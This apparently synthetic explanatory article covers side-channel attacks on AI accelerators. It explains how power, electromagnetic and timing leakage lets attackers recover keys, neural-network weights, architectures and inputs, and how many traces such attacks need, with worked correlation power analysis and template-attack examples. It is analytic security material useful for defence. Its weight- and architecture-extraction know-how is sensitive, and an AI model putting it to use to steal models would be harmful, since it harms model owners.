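# Side-channel leakage of secrets from AI accelerators and the number of observations attacks need

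## Protected values, leaking signals and what counts as one observation

A side channel is a physical or timing effect of a computation that depends on the data the computation processes. When a chip multiplies two numbers, the power it draws varies slightly with the numbers, and so does the electromagnetic field around it. The running time of some operations also varies with the data. Someone who measures these effects often enough can infer the numbers without finding any flaw in the software.

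Researchers introduced differential power analysis in the 1990s to extract cryptographic keys from smart cards. Attackers had applied it to hundreds of devices by the time Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2011) reviewed it in *Introduction to differential power analysis*. In 2019, Lejla Batina and colleagues used it to recover a neural network's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the network behaves, from a microcontroller. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) later extracted weights from the GPUs in Nvidia's small Jetson modules in *BarraCUDA*.

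GPUs and Google's TPUs are AI accelerators, chips that specialise in the arithmetic of neural networks. Some accelerators run on FPGAs, chips whose circuits the owner can reconfigure after manufacture. All of them hold values that someone wants to keep secret and leak a little information about them. The number of observations an attacker needs matters to the owner because each one requires time and access. An observation is either a trace, meaning the recorded power or electromagnetic signal from one run of the target computation, or a single timed run.

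### Inside an accelerator

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of weighted sums. The chip multiplies an input by a weight, adds the product to a running total, called the partial sum, and repeats with the next pair. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, write this step as $z_{i+1} = w_i \cdot x_i + z_i$ with $z_0 = 0$, where $w$ is the weight, $x$ the input and $z$ the partial sum. With weights 2 and 5 and inputs 3 and 4, the partial sum goes from 0 to 6 to 26. The chip keeps the partial sum in a register, a small store next to the arithmetic units, and overwrites it with each new total.

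Accelerators are fast because they do many multiply-and-add steps at once. The first TPU had a grid of 256 × 256 multiply-and-add units feeding 32-bit accumulators that held the partial sums, according to *Tools and Methodologies for System-Level Design* (2025). In a grid of this type, each cell multiplies a weight by an input, adds the product to the total from the previous cell and passes the result on, as *Balanced segmentation of CNNs for multi-TPU inference* (2025) explains for Google's small Edge TPU. According to Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, the grid in TPU v2 (2017) performed 32,768 operations per clock cycle, and Ironwood (2025) has four grids of 256 × 256 cells. TPU v2 multiplied 16-bit numbers but accumulated the products in 32 bits. An attacker has to know the format of the partial sum to predict how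 its bits change.

A GPU instead runs a program as many small threads on multiple multiprocessors, each with its own registers. According to NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, threads run in groups of 32, called warps, and all threads in a warp execute the same instruction at the same time. Some other GPUs use groups of 64. In a matrix multiplication, the threads of a warp work on the same slices of weights or inputs, so many registers change together and a sensor outside the chip picks up their combined activity.

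### Four kinds of secret

The smallest secret is a cryptographic key, which an accelerator holds when it encrypts data. A key for AES-128, a standard cipher, is 16 bytes long. Kocher and colleagues show that an attacker can test each byte separately against its 256 possible values, which takes only 4,096 tests in all. Until the owner replaces the key, every encryption gives an attacker another observation of the same 16 bytes.

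Weights are also constant while the owner keeps the same version of the model in service, but there are far more of them. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, contrast the short, fixed length of keys with the millions or billions of weights in a network, and Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, put the largest models at up to trillions. Each weight typically takes 4 to 16 bits. The secret part can be much smaller than the model, because many developers start from a public model and train only a small set of changes, a method called LoRA. An attacker who has the public model needs only those changes. Weights also tolerate small errors, so a copied network with slightly wrong weights may classify images as well as the original, whereas one wrong bit makes an AES key useless.

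A network's architecture consists of the type of each layer, its number of nodes, the sizes, number, strides and padding of its filters, and the activation function, which the network applies to each finished sum (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2024, *TPUXtract*). It is a comparatively easy target because each layer has only a handful of settings, which stay constant for as long as the model runs, and because many commercial architectures are variations on published ones, which leaves attackers fewer possibilities to test. Attackers also need it, since every attack on weights in *SoK*, a survey of physical attacks on neural networks (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), either recovers the architecture first or assumes that the attacker knows it.

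By contrast, the chip processes a user input, such as a medical image or a chatbot prompt, only once, so an attacker cannot collect a hundred thousand traces of a prompt that somebody sends a single time. Repetition within the run partly makes up for this, since the chip multiplies the same input value by many different weights. An attacker who knows the weights can combine the leakage from all those multiplications in one trace.

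### Why power, emission and time depend on data

Almost all digital chips use a transistor technology called CMOS, in which a logic gate consumes most of its data-dependent power when its output changes. Standaert, in *Introduction to Side-Channel Attacks*, gives the dynamic power of a gate as

$$P_{dyn} = C_L \cdot V_{DD}^2 \cdot P_{0 \to 1} \cdot f$$

Here $C_L$ is the capacitance the gate must charge, $V_{DD}$ the supply voltage, $f$ the clock frequency and $P_{0 \to 1}$ the probability that the output goes from 0 to 1. Design and settings fix the first three, but $P_{0 \to 1}$ depends on the data, so the power does too. The current that charges a gate also produces a magnetic field whose strength and direction depend on the current. An electromagnetic probe can therefore detect the current's direction, which a power measurement doesn't show.

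Any one bit has only a small effect on the measured signal. Kocher and colleagues recorded 4,000 encryptions on a smart card, all with the same key and each with a different random text. They took the readings from the moment when the card computed one particular value and sorted them by that value's lowest bit. On a scale from 0 to 255, the average was 116.9 when the bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0, while individual readings had a standard deviation of about 10 around those averages. A single reading therefore reveals very little about the bit, but averaging thousands of them separates the two cases clearly. The number of readings needed depends chiefly on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance that the targeted value causes divided by the variance of everything else in the measurement.

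To exploit the effect, an attacker needs a rule that turns a guessed value into a predicted power level, and attackers mostly use two simple rules. The first uses the Hamming weight of a value, which is the number of 1 bits in it, so 10110010 has a Hamming weight of 4. The second uses the Hamming distance between two values, which is the number of positions in which they differ. If 10011010 replaces 10110010 in a register, two bits flip and the distance is 2, even though both values have a Hamming weight of 4. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues associate the first rule with values that travel over a shared connection inside the chip and the second with registers that the chip overwrites. Partial sums fit the second case, although the BarraCUDA attack succeeded with both rules.

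Neither rule is exact. Standaert points out that both assume every bit contributes equally and a change from 0 to 1 looks the same as a change from 1 to 0. Real circuits deviate, and the mismatch behaves like extra noise. Still, the rules are good enough for correlation power analysis, the standard attack, which ranks guesses for a secret by how well the power predicted from each guess correlates with the measured power.

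Execution time is a cruder signal because it is one number for the whole run, while a BarraCUDA trace has up to 400,000 samples. It can vary with the data because programs branch, caches may or may not hold the requested value, and some instructions take longer on some operands. Some accelerators also skip multiplications by zero to save time, so the duration reveals how many zeros there were. Activation functions can run faster for some inputs than for others, and *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (2026) identifies them as a particularly informative source of leakage.

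Timing on GPUs also depends on how they fetch memory. A GPU merges the requests of a warp's threads into blocks of 32 bytes. According to NVIDIA's *Writing CUDA SIMT Kernels*, 32 threads that each request four bytes need only four transfers if the addresses are adjacent, but 32 if they are far apart. If a program computes its addresses from a secret, as a cipher does when it looks up values in a table, its running time can depend on the secret. An ordinary matrix multiplication reads the same addresses in the same order whatever the weights are, which is one reason timing attacks on networks have mostly revealed architectures and inputs. According to *Guess My Weight* (2026), earlier timing attacks have revealed activation functions, while the attacks most relevant to weights correlate power or electromagnetic traces with predictions.

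### Where the attacker stands

An attacker with physical access to the chip is in the strongest position. Networks now run in cameras, drones and cars, and whoever has the device can open it, hold a probe in the chip's near field and measure as many runs as they like. They can usually feed the device inputs as well, and how much this helps depends on the arithmetic. In *BarraCUDA*, known random inputs were enough to recover 16-bit weights. For 8-bit weights, the GPU adds up to four products in one instruction, so the register depends on up to four unknown weights, which have about 4.3 billion possible combinations. Setting three of the four inputs to zero reduces this to 256.

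An attacker with a far-field antenna, placed some distance away, doesn't need to open anything. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues picked up signals from a desktop GPU running a language model at 25 cm, and at 100 cm through glass. The signal is weaker at a distance, and the antenna picks up the whole chip at once. The antenna also gives no control over inputs, so the attacker must either know what the model is processing or be one of its users. Even a user who writes the prompts has limited control over the values a language model multiplies, because the model first converts each piece of text into a fixed list of numbers.

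Software on the same machine is the typical threat in a cloud, where several customers share hardware. Such a program can time its own memory accesses, or the delays when a GPU switches between customers, and infer what another customer is running. Software can also measure power. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a remote attack on cloud FPGAs that obtained users' inputs through the power side channel. An attacker sharing the hardware can influence the victim's inputs only if the victim also runs a service that answers requests.

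The remaining attacker is the remote user, who has access only to such a service. Remote users choose their own inputs freely but can measure little more than response time, which includes network delays. Timing can still be enough for some purposes. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an attack that predicted a neural network's classifications from the time it saved by skipping zeros. The operator can limit how many requests each user makes, but not once an attacker has physical possession of the device.

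### What a trace count counts

Published counts of the observations an attack needs range from fewer than ten traces to twenty million. Differences in the chips and secrets explain much of this range, but so do differences in how each group counts.

Many attacks begin with profiling, which means learning how a chip leaks on an identical device whose secrets the attacker controls. The survey by Horváth and colleagues treats access to such a device and the absence of countermeasures on the target as standard assumptions. Standaert gives a range of a few hundred to a few thousand traces for a statistical model of a simple device. BarraCUDA needed about 30,000 traces to find the moment at which one weight leaks. None of these traces come from the victim's device, so limiting how often that device may run doesn't reduce them. Counting only attack traces can therefore greatly understate the effort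 when most of it went into profiling.

Averaging can also make the reported number of observations misleading. If an attacker runs the same computation on the same data 100 times and averages the recordings, most of the random noise cancels. A thousand such averaged traces represent 100,000 runs of the device, and a paper may report either number. Averaging neighbouring samples within one trace is also common, but it doesn't change the number of runs.

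Multiplying the number of traces needed per weight by the number of weights can greatly overestimate the total, because attackers can reuse traces. Kocher and colleagues reuse one set of traces for all 16 bytes of an AES key, because each byte correlates with a different feature of the same recordings. BarraCUDA does the same with 16-bit weights. It recovered 9,564 parameters on the Jetson Nano with an upper limit of 20 million traces, collected only once, whereas multiplying would give 191 billion. With chosen inputs, the reuse is only partial. In the 8-bit attack on a fully connected layer, one set of about 300,000 traces serves all 512 nodes, since they receive the same inputs, but the attacker would presumably need a new set for each of the four input positions, which are made non-zero one at a time.

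The 300,000 figure is an average. The hardest weight in BarraCUDA's 8-bit experiments took up to 3 million traces, so a paper's count depends heavily on whether it reports the typical weight or the worst one. Some counts come from simulation instead of hardware. Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker who sees the Hamming weight or distance without noise. This attacker needed fewer than ten traces to recover a full AES key, but more than 150,000 for even simple networks. The comparison between ciphers and networks is fair, but neither number is an estimate of how many measurements a real chip would require. With realistic noise, the first layer of a network alone took more than ten million traces.

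An attack also takes computing time, sometimes more than the time needed to collect the traces. Collecting the traces for the Jetson Nano took ten days. The analysis then took about six minutes per 16-bit weight, because the program has to test some 35,000 candidate values against millions of traces. At that rate, one machine would need roughly 40 days for all 9,564 parameters, and more than 11 years for every million weights. A rich attacker can easily shorten the analysis by splitting it across many machines, but still has to record the traces from a device that holds the secret.

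## How the number of traces follows from signal and noise

The number of traces an attack needs depends mostly on how strongly the power predicted from the correct guess of the secret correlates with the power the attacker measures. A designer who can estimate this correlation can estimate the trace count without carrying out the attack.

### Correlation power analysis step by step

*Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model*, by Brier, Clavier and Olivier, described correlation power analysis (CPA) for chips that encrypt data. Hou's *Cryptography and Embedded System Security* applies it to measurements of a chip running PRESENT, a small cipher that processes data four bits at a time. The chip encrypted 5,000 random texts with the same key, and each trace has 3,600 samples. The attack targets four bits of the key, so there are 16 possible guesses, 0 to 15.

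The attacker knows the texts. The cipher combines four bits of each text with the four key bits by XOR, which gives 1 wherever two bits differ. It then replaces the result with an entry from a fixed public table called an S-box. The four text bits have the value 9 in the first text and 12 in the second.

For each guess, the attacker calculates what the S-box would have produced. If the key bits were 0, the first two outputs would be 14 and 4 (1110 and 0100 in binary), with Hamming weights of 3 and 1. The weights would be 2 and 3 if the key bits were 1, and 2 and 0 if they were 9. Repeating this for all the texts gives 5,000 predictions for each guess.

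The attacker then compares each list with the measured power, one sample at a time, using the correlation coefficient

$$r = \frac{\sum_j (h_j - \bar h)(p_j - \bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (h_j - \bar h)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (p_j - \bar p)^2}}$$

where $h_j$ is the prediction for trace $j$, $p_j$ is the measured power in that trace, and a bar marks an average. The coefficient is 1 or −1 if one quantity follows the other exactly along a straight line, and close to 0 if they have nothing to do with each other. Finally, the attacker ranks the guesses by the largest absolute correlation that each reaches anywhere in the trace. The right guess, 9, reached 0.87 at the moment when the chip looked up the S-box. It reached only 0.76 when Hou predicted the power from the output value itself, so the Hamming weight describes this chip better.

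An attack on a neural network's weights takes the same steps. The known input is the number that the network multiplies by a weight, each guess is a possible value of that weight, and the prediction is the Hamming weight or Hamming distance of the resulting partial sum.

### From correlation to a trace count

With few traces, wrong guesses also correlate with the measurements by chance. The chance correlation is typically about $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ traces, so it is around 0.1 with 100 traces and 0.01 with 10,000. The right guess stands out only when its own correlation is clearly larger than that. Mangard (2004), in *Hardware Countermeasures against DPA*, turned this idea into a calculation that designers can use while they are still working on a chip. The usual form of the estimate is

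$$N = 3 + 8\left(\frac{z}{\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}}\right)^2$$

Here $r$ is the true correlation for the right guess, and $z$ sets the confidence. For 99.99% confidence, $z$ is about 3.72, because a normally distributed quantity is more than 3.72 standard deviations above its mean about once in 10,000 cases.

The formula follows from a standard result in statistics. If we apply the transformation $\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$ to a correlation measured on $N$ traces, the outcome is close to normally distributed with a variance of $1/(N-3)$. The difference between the right guess and one wrong guess then has a variance of $2/(N-3)$, because both are noisy. Requiring the expected difference to be $z$ standard deviations gives

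$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} = z\sqrt{\frac{2}{N-3}}$$

and solving for $N$ gives Mangard's estimate. For small $r$ the logarithm is almost exactly $2r$, so the estimate simplifies to $2z^2/r^2$, or roughly $28/r^2$.

A correlation of 0.1 therefore requires about 2,750 traces, a correlation of 0.01 about 277,000 and a correlation of 0.001 about 28 million. Each tenfold drop in correlation multiplies the count by 100. The BarraCUDA attackers' limit of 20 million traces on the Jetson Nano would be enough for a correlation as low as 0.0012.

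### Why halving the signal-to-noise ratio doubles the count

The correlation itself depends on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Brier and colleagues model the measured power as $W = aH + b$, where $H$ is the Hamming distance, $a$ is the power each flipped bit adds, and $b$ is everything else in the measurement. If the noise $b$ doesn't depend on $H$, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{a\sigma_H}{\sqrt{a^2\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_b^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{SNR}{1 + SNR}}$$

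where $\sigma_H$ and $\sigma_b$ are the standard deviations of $H$ and $b$, and the SNR is $a^2\sigma_H^2/\sigma_b^2$. When the SNR is far below 1, the denominator $1 + SNR$ is almost 1, so $r^2$ is nearly equal to the SNR and the trace count is about $28/SNR$. Halving the SNR therefore doubles the count, whereas halving the correlation quadruples it.

For example, the Hamming weight of a random 8-bit value has a variance of 2. If each 1 bit adds one unit of power and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 units, the SNR is 2/100, or 0.02, and an attack needs about 1,400 traces. Doubling the noise variance halves the SNR to 0.01 and raises the count to about 2,780. Halving the SNR has a smaller effect when the SNR is high, and going from 1 to 0.5 raises the count only from 39 to 67.

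The same calculation applies to the smart card that Kocher and colleagues measured. One bit shifted the average reading by 5 units, and individual readings had a standard deviation of about 10. The averages for 0 and 1 each lie 2.5 units from their midpoint, so the signal variance is 6.25 and the SNR is about 0.06. At that SNR, around 450 traces would be enough to confirm the right guess from a single bit, though Kocher and colleagues recorded 4,000.

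To measure the SNR of a real chip, an evaluator who knows the secret sorts the traces by the targeted value and averages each group. The variance of the group averages estimates the signal, and the variance within the groups estimates the noise. Hou did this with 10,000 traces and the 16 possible S-box outputs. At one point in time away from the strongest leakage, the measured SNR was 0.00157. Each group had only about 625 traces, so noise alone would give the averages a variance of about 1/625 of the noise variance, or an apparent SNR of 0.0016. The measured value is therefore indistinguishable from no signal. A real SNR of 0.0005 could easily go unnoticed in such a test, although by Mangard's estimate an attacker could exploit it with about 55,000 traces.

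These calculations assume that the attacker combines traces from an unprotected chip. Masking, a defence that splits each secret into random parts, makes the number of traces needed rise much faster than $1/SNR$.

### What averaging repeated traces gains

Averaging $m$ traces of the same computation leaves the signal unchanged but divides the variance of the random noise by $m$, so the SNR is $m$ times higher. The attack then needs fewer averaged traces, but each takes $m$ runs of the device. The table shows the effect for an SNR of 0.01, according to Mangard's estimate.

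| Runs averaged into one trace | SNR after averaging | Averaged traces needed | Total runs of the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 2,780 | 2,780 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 289 | 2,890 |
| 100 | 1 | 39 | 3,900 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 11 | 11,000 |

Averaging never reduces the total number of runs an attack needs. Moderate averaging adds almost no runs to that total, but once the SNR is around 1, further averaging mostly wastes runs because noise is no longer the main obstacle. The attacker would learn more by using those runs on new inputs, which separate the guesses in new ways.

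The benefit is in the analysis, because testing a guess against 39 traces takes about one seventieth of the computing time needed for 2,780. The recordings also take up much less space. This helps considerably when the attacker has to test tens of thousands of candidate values for every weight.

Averaging only removes noise that differs from run to run. The other arithmetic units in an accelerator also add noise, and if they process the same data in every run, their contribution doesn't change and stays in the average. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (Brosch, Probst and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps this noise in its analysis even though it sets all random noise to zero.

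### Where the estimate goes wrong

Mangard's formula compares the right guess with a single wrong guess whose true correlation is zero. Both parts of this assumption can fail.

First, there are usually many wrong guesses, and each could score highest by chance. BarraCUDA tested about 35,000 candidates for each 16-bit weight. Keeping the total risk of error at 1% across that many candidates would require a $z$ of about 5 instead of 3.72, which raises the trace count by a factor of about 1.8. The correction is modest because the trace count grows only slowly with the number of guesses.

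The other problem is more serious, because some wrong guesses make nearly the same predictions as the right one. Brier and colleagues show that if a guessed value has $k$ wrong bits out of $m$, its correlation is $(m-2k)/m$ times that of the right value. With one wrong bit out of eight, the factor is 75%. In DES, an older cipher, they found a wrong guess for one S-box that predicts a particular output bit correctly for 56 of the 64 possible inputs. They call the false signals from such guesses "ghost peaks".

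When the signal is weak, a wrong guess whose correlation is a fraction $c$ of the right guess's multiplies the number of traces needed by $1/(1-c)$. At $c = 0.75$, for example, the gap between the two correlations is a quarter of what the formula assumes, which alone would multiply the number of traces by 16. But the attacker tests both guesses on the same traces, so the two results share most of their noise, and the actual factor is about 4. At $c = 0.99$, the attack needs 100 times as many traces.

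Attacks on ciphers mostly avoid this problem because an S-box scrambles its input, which unintentionally helps the attacker. A guess that is wrong by one bit usually leads to quite different outputs, so Hou targets the S-box output instead of the XOR before it. Multiplication doesn't scramble its inputs, so two almost equal weights give almost equal products, and their predictions may differ in only a few traces out of many.

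### Success rate, key rank and guessing entropy

A trace count means little without a success rate, the probability that the attack ranks the correct guess first after that many traces. Researchers usually estimate this rate by repeating the attack many times on different sets of traces and counting the successes.

The key rank is the number of wrong guesses that an attack ranked above the right one. It shows how close an unsuccessful attack came, and a rank of 0 means the attack recovered the secret. The guessing entropy is the average key rank over many repetitions of the attack. Some authors count ranks from 1, so a perfect attack has a guessing entropy of 1.

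Guessing entropy and success rate can lead to different conclusions about the same device. Suppose an attack on one key byte ranks the correct value at 0 in 95 of 100 repetitions and at 200 in the other five. Its guessing entropy is 10, and its success rate is 95%. An attack that ranks the correct value at 10 every time has the same guessing entropy but a success rate of zero.

An attacker can still recover a cryptographic key when the correct value of each byte has a rank above 0. If an attack narrows each of the 16 bytes of an AES key to four candidates, about 4.3 billion combinations remain, and an ordinary computer can test them all against one known encryption. An owner who looks only at the success rate for the first guess would consider this key safe. If the attacker can't check combinations, all 16 first guesses must be right, and a 90% success rate for each byte gives only an 18.5%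 chance of that.

### A lower bound from information theory

Mangard's estimate applies to CPA, and a better attack may need fewer traces. *Best Information is Most Successful*, by de Chérisey, Guilley and colleagues, gives a minimum that applies to every attack. The paper treats the chip as a noisy communication channel that transmits the secret to the attacker. An unknown 8-bit value has an uncertainty of 8 bits, and the attacker can't be sure of it until the traces have provided 8 bits of information. The attacker therefore needs at least as many traces as the uncertainty of the secret divided by the information per trace.

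The second quantity is bounded by a result of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. If the noise follows a normal distribution, one reading carries at most $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + SNR)$ bits. For a secret of $n$ random bits this gives

$$N \geq \frac{n}{\frac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + SNR)}$$

At an SNR of 0.01, a reading carries at most 0.0072 bits, so recovering an 8-bit value with certainty takes at least 1,115 traces. Mangard's estimate for CPA at the same SNR is 2,780 traces, about 2.5 times as many. Better analysis alone could therefore reduce the number of traces by a factor of at most about 2.5.

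Attackers who accept a lower probability of success $P$ need less information. In that case, de Chérisey and colleagues replace the $n$ in the numerator by

$$n - (1-P)\log_2(2^n - 1) - H_2(P)$$

where $H_2(P) = -P\log_2 P - (1-P)\log_2(1-P)$ is the uncertainty about whether the attack succeeds. For an 8-bit value and a 50% chance of success this is about 3 bits, which reduces the minimum from 1,115 traces to about 420.

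The simple bound underestimates how many traces an attacker needs because it treats every trace as equally informative. Later traces partly repeat information from earlier ones, and the total can never exceed $n$ bits. De Chérisey and colleagues therefore also derive a sharper figure from a curve that levels off at $n$. They chose the curve's shape because it fitted their simulations, so the sharper figure is a good prediction, but only the simple bound is proven under the stated assumptions.

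They compared the sharper figure with actual CPA attacks on DES, using public traces from an evaluation board. Each of the eight S-boxes depends on 6 key bits, so there are 64 possible guesses for each. The table shows the two S-boxes with the highest SNR and two of those with the lowest, along with Mangard's estimate calculated from the same SNR.

| SNR | Information-based prediction (99% success) | Mangard's estimate | Traces CPA actually needed (99% success) |
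|---|---|---|---|
| 0.151 | 107 | 195 | 190 |
| 0.144 | 112 | 204 | 230 |
| 0.071 | 220 | 402 | 450 |
| 0.064 | 243 | 444 | 300 |

CPA needed 1.2 to 2.3 times as many traces as the information-based prediction across all eight S-boxes. Mangard's estimate was within about 20% of the measured number for seven of them and almost 50% too high for the eighth. De Chérisey and colleagues call his formula "untrustworthy in practice" because the results for different wrong guesses are not independent. The formula evidently gives good estimates for S-boxes, but it is much more likely to fail where wrong guesses resemble the right one, as they do for weights.

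The simple bound grows with the size of the secret, but Mangard's estimate does not, because it ignores the number of guesses. For a weak signal, the bound is about $11/SNR$ traces for an 8-bit value and $22/SNR$ for a 16-bit one, whereas Mangard's estimate is $28/SNR$ for both. The choice between them matters little for comparing devices. Mangard, Oswald and Standaert (2011) conclude in *One for all* that the number of traces and the information per trace are equally suitable measures of a device's vulnerability in the attack setting they define.

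An attack may need more traces than the minimum the bound gives, and it may need fewer on a given chip if the SNR used to calculate the bound is too low. A better probe raises the SNR and so lowers the minimum. The worked example also assumes that the attacker uses one sample from each trace, while a real trace may leak the same value at several moments. CESCA Lab, a research group on side channels, points out that nobody, including the chip's manufacturer, knows the true probability distribution of the leakage, so the information per trace can only be estimated. If the estimate is too low, the calculated minimum is too high and the owner has a false sense of security.

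### Template attacks: learning the leakage first

CPA relies on a simple rule such as the Hamming weight and examines one sample at a time. A template attack replaces the rule with measurements from profiling. The attacker sorts the profiling traces by the value processed and records each group's average signal and noise as a template. The attacker then uses the templates to look for the secret that makes the target's traces most probable.

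In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues used this method to recover all 32 bits of a neural-network weight. They attacked a microcontroller running a network with layers of 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons, and recovered the first weight of the first layer, which was 1.43. The attacker knew the architecture and chose the input $x$ that the chip multiplied by this weight.

For the profiling, they recorded 50,000 traces using 500 networks with random weights and 100 different inputs for each. They knew the first weight in every network, so they could calculate each product and its Hamming weight. The other weights also varied between networks, which made the templates less sensitive to their influence. From each trace they kept only the readings at the five moments where the power correlated best with the Hamming weight of the product. They calculated the average of these readings, $\mu_c$,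 for every Hamming weight $c$, and a single matrix $\Sigma$ for all Hamming weights that describes the size of the noise and how it is correlated between the five moments. Some Hamming weights were too rare to average, so they estimated the averages for those by extending a straight line through the others.

In the attack, every candidate weight $w$ predicts a product for each trace and therefore a Hamming weight $c_i(w)$. The score of the candidate is

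$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_i (t_i - \mu_{c_i(w)})^T\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (t_i - \mu_{c_i(w)})$$

where $t_i$ contains the five readings from trace $i$. The score drops whenever the readings are far from what the candidate predicts, and it drops less if the noise at those moments is large. The candidate with the highest score wins. This uses all five moments together, while CPA would look for the single best one.

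A 32-bit weight has about 4.3 billion possible values, too many to score easily, so Fillo and colleagues searched in stages. They first tested 40,001 evenly spaced values between −2 and 2, comparing only the leading 17 bits of the products. They then searched the six best regions more finely, using 23 bits, and finally scored 22,550 exact values using all 32 bits. The whole search covered fewer than 64,000 candidates.

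The researchers repeated the attack 100 times on random selections from 5,000 attack traces. It recovered every bit of the weight in 64% of cases with 38 traces, in 88% with 73 and in 99% with 171. From 263 traces on, all 100 repetitions succeeded. But 263 traces don't guarantee success, because when the researchers used the traces in the order they were recorded, a wrong candidate stayed ahead until trace 446.

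These numbers are small because the signal was strong. At the five moments, the correlation with the Hamming weight was 0.74 to 0.93, which corresponds to an SNR of about 1.2 to 6.4. Mangard's estimate for such correlations is 13 to 34 traces, far below 171. The difference comes from wrong guesses that resemble the right one. The attack quickly eliminated the weight's nearest neighbours, but took much longer to eliminate half, a quarter, a sixteenth and a 256th of the true weight. Dividing a floating-point number by a power of two changes only its few exponent bits, so the products of these guesses match the true product in all other bits.

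### What 171 traces cost

The attack took 50,171 traces, 99.7% of them for profiling. An attacker who wants one weight from one device needs all of these traces, but one who targets a thousand devices of the same model could spread the profiling over all of them, provided that the templates transfer between devices.

Fillo and colleagues profiled and attacked the same board, only reprogramming it in between, so they didn't test whether a profile built on one device works on another. Two chips of the same type never leak in exactly the same way because of small manufacturing differences, and even a new measurement session can shift the signal. The paper leaves both problems to future work. In a real theft, the attacker would have to profile a different device from the one that holds the secret, and would probably need more than 171 attack traces, extra profiling on several boards, or both.

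The count of 171 traces also applies to a single weight, in a position unusually favourable to the attacker. It is used in the first multiplication of the first layer, which involves only that weight and an input the attacker chooses. Deeper in the network, the input to each multiplication depends on earlier weights, which the attacker would have to recover first. The other weights might not need another 171 traces each, because one recording covers many multiplications, but the researchers attacked no others.

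The chip also makes the attack easier than an accelerator would. It performs one operation at a time, whereas thousands overlap on a GPU. Although the chip has a floating-point unit, the researchers' program carried out each multiplication as a sequence of simpler instructions, which gave the product several opportunities to leak. Qaiss and colleagues found that ten million traces, about 60,000 times as many as 171, were insufficient for one layer at realistic noise. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the ten million traces were for a whole layer on a simulated noisy chip without profiling, while the 171 were for a single weight on a quiet chip after extensive profiling.

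## Model architecture and user inputs: secrets that few traces reveal

An attacker can recover most of a network's architecture from a single trace, whereas recovering one weight took 171 traces even on a quiet microcontroller. Architecture takes fewer traces because it affects more of the signal. The size of a layer changes how long the chip works, how many of its arithmetic units are busy and how often it fetches data from memory, which affects thousands of samples in a single trace. A weight changes only the number of bits that flip in a register at a few moments.

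### Why layers are visible in a trace

*AI Attacks AI* (Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay, 2025) recovers layer sizes from the power signal of NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source accelerator design. The experiments ran its smallest version, which applies up to eight filters at once, on an FPGA. The signal was stronger when more filters worked in parallel. The chip processed a layer with 20 filters in batches of 8, 8 and 4, and all three were visible in the signal. An attacker can therefore count the batches and use the strength of the last one to find the exact number of filters. Similarly, a layer with 500 nodes produced 62 long peaks, one for every eight nodes, and a smaller peak for the remaining four.

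Other settings changed the duration. Layers with larger filters took longer, with 3×3 the fastest, then 5×5, then 7×7. Padding, which adds empty pixels around the edge of an image, made a layer slower. A larger stride, which moves the filter farther at each step, made it faster. A pooling layer replaces each small group of pixels with either their maximum or their average. Its type was the hardest setting to detect because both types take the same time and use about the same power.

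These effects depend on the operations the chip performs and very little on the numbers it processes, so the attacker doesn't need to know the inputs. Gupta and colleagues also point out that masking randomises values such as weights but leaves the number, types and order of the layers visible.

There are also far fewer possible architectures for a network than possible sets of weights. In TPUXtract, an attack on Google's Edge TPU, Kurian and colleagues allowed for 5,528 possible configurations of each layer, or 12.4 bits of uncertainty, compared with 8 bits for a typical weight. But a layer lasts 6,000 to 10,000 samples in their traces, so each sample needs to provide only 0.001 to 0.002 bits on average to identify it. The largest network they attacked has 242 layers, or about 3,000 bits in total, while a million 8-bit weights contain 8 million bits.

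### Recognising known layers and building new templates

The simplest attacks identify a whole network from a list of known ones. *CNN Architecture Extraction on Edge GPU* analysed the electromagnetic emission of a Jetson Nano's GPU while it ran each of 15 popular image-recognition networks. This kind of attack fails if the victim uses a network that is not on the list.

Gupta and colleagues identified individual architecture settings instead. They built about 42 small networks that differed in one setting or another, recorded the power consumption of each as it ran, and trained eight classifiers on the traces. They then attacked LeNet, an older network for reading handwritten digits, using 100 traces of its first convolution and pooling layers. The classifiers were right for 97% to 100% of the traces on the convolution settings, 99% on the size and stride of the pooling filter, and 95% on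 the pooling type.

These percentages are less impressive than they look because each classifier had few options. A random guess would be right a third of the time for the three filter sizes and half the time for the two pooling types. The single trace was also recorded in pieces over repeated runs, because the researchers' oscilloscope couldn't store a whole run at high resolution. The test was realistic in one respect, though, because Linux was running its own tasks on the same chip throughout.

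Classifiers trained in advance don't scale well to deep networks, because a layer's signal also depends on the layers before it. Kurian and colleagues compared two networks whose second layers had identical settings but whose first layers had 8 and 32 filters. The second layers produced very different signals because they processed inputs of different sizes. An attacker who prepares for every possible first layer needs about 5,500 classes, but preparing for every combination of two layers takes about 30 million.

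TPUXtract avoids this by building its templates during the attack. The attacker first records a trace of the victim's network processing a random input, then loads a one-layer network for each of the 5,528 configurations onto the same device and records one trace of each. A program slides each template along the victim's trace and calculates the correlation at every position. The highest correlation identifies the first layer's configuration and when it starts. The attacker then builds two-layer networks that all begin with this layer, tries every configuration for the second, and continues in the same way until the victim's trace ends. The number of templates therefore grows linearly with the number of layers instead of exponentially.

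Kurian and colleagues tested the attack on 18 real networks with 28 to 242 layers. It recovered 14 without error and got 99.91% of settings right on average. In one network, it got only one of 308 settings wrong, reporting 963 nodes for a layer that had 965.

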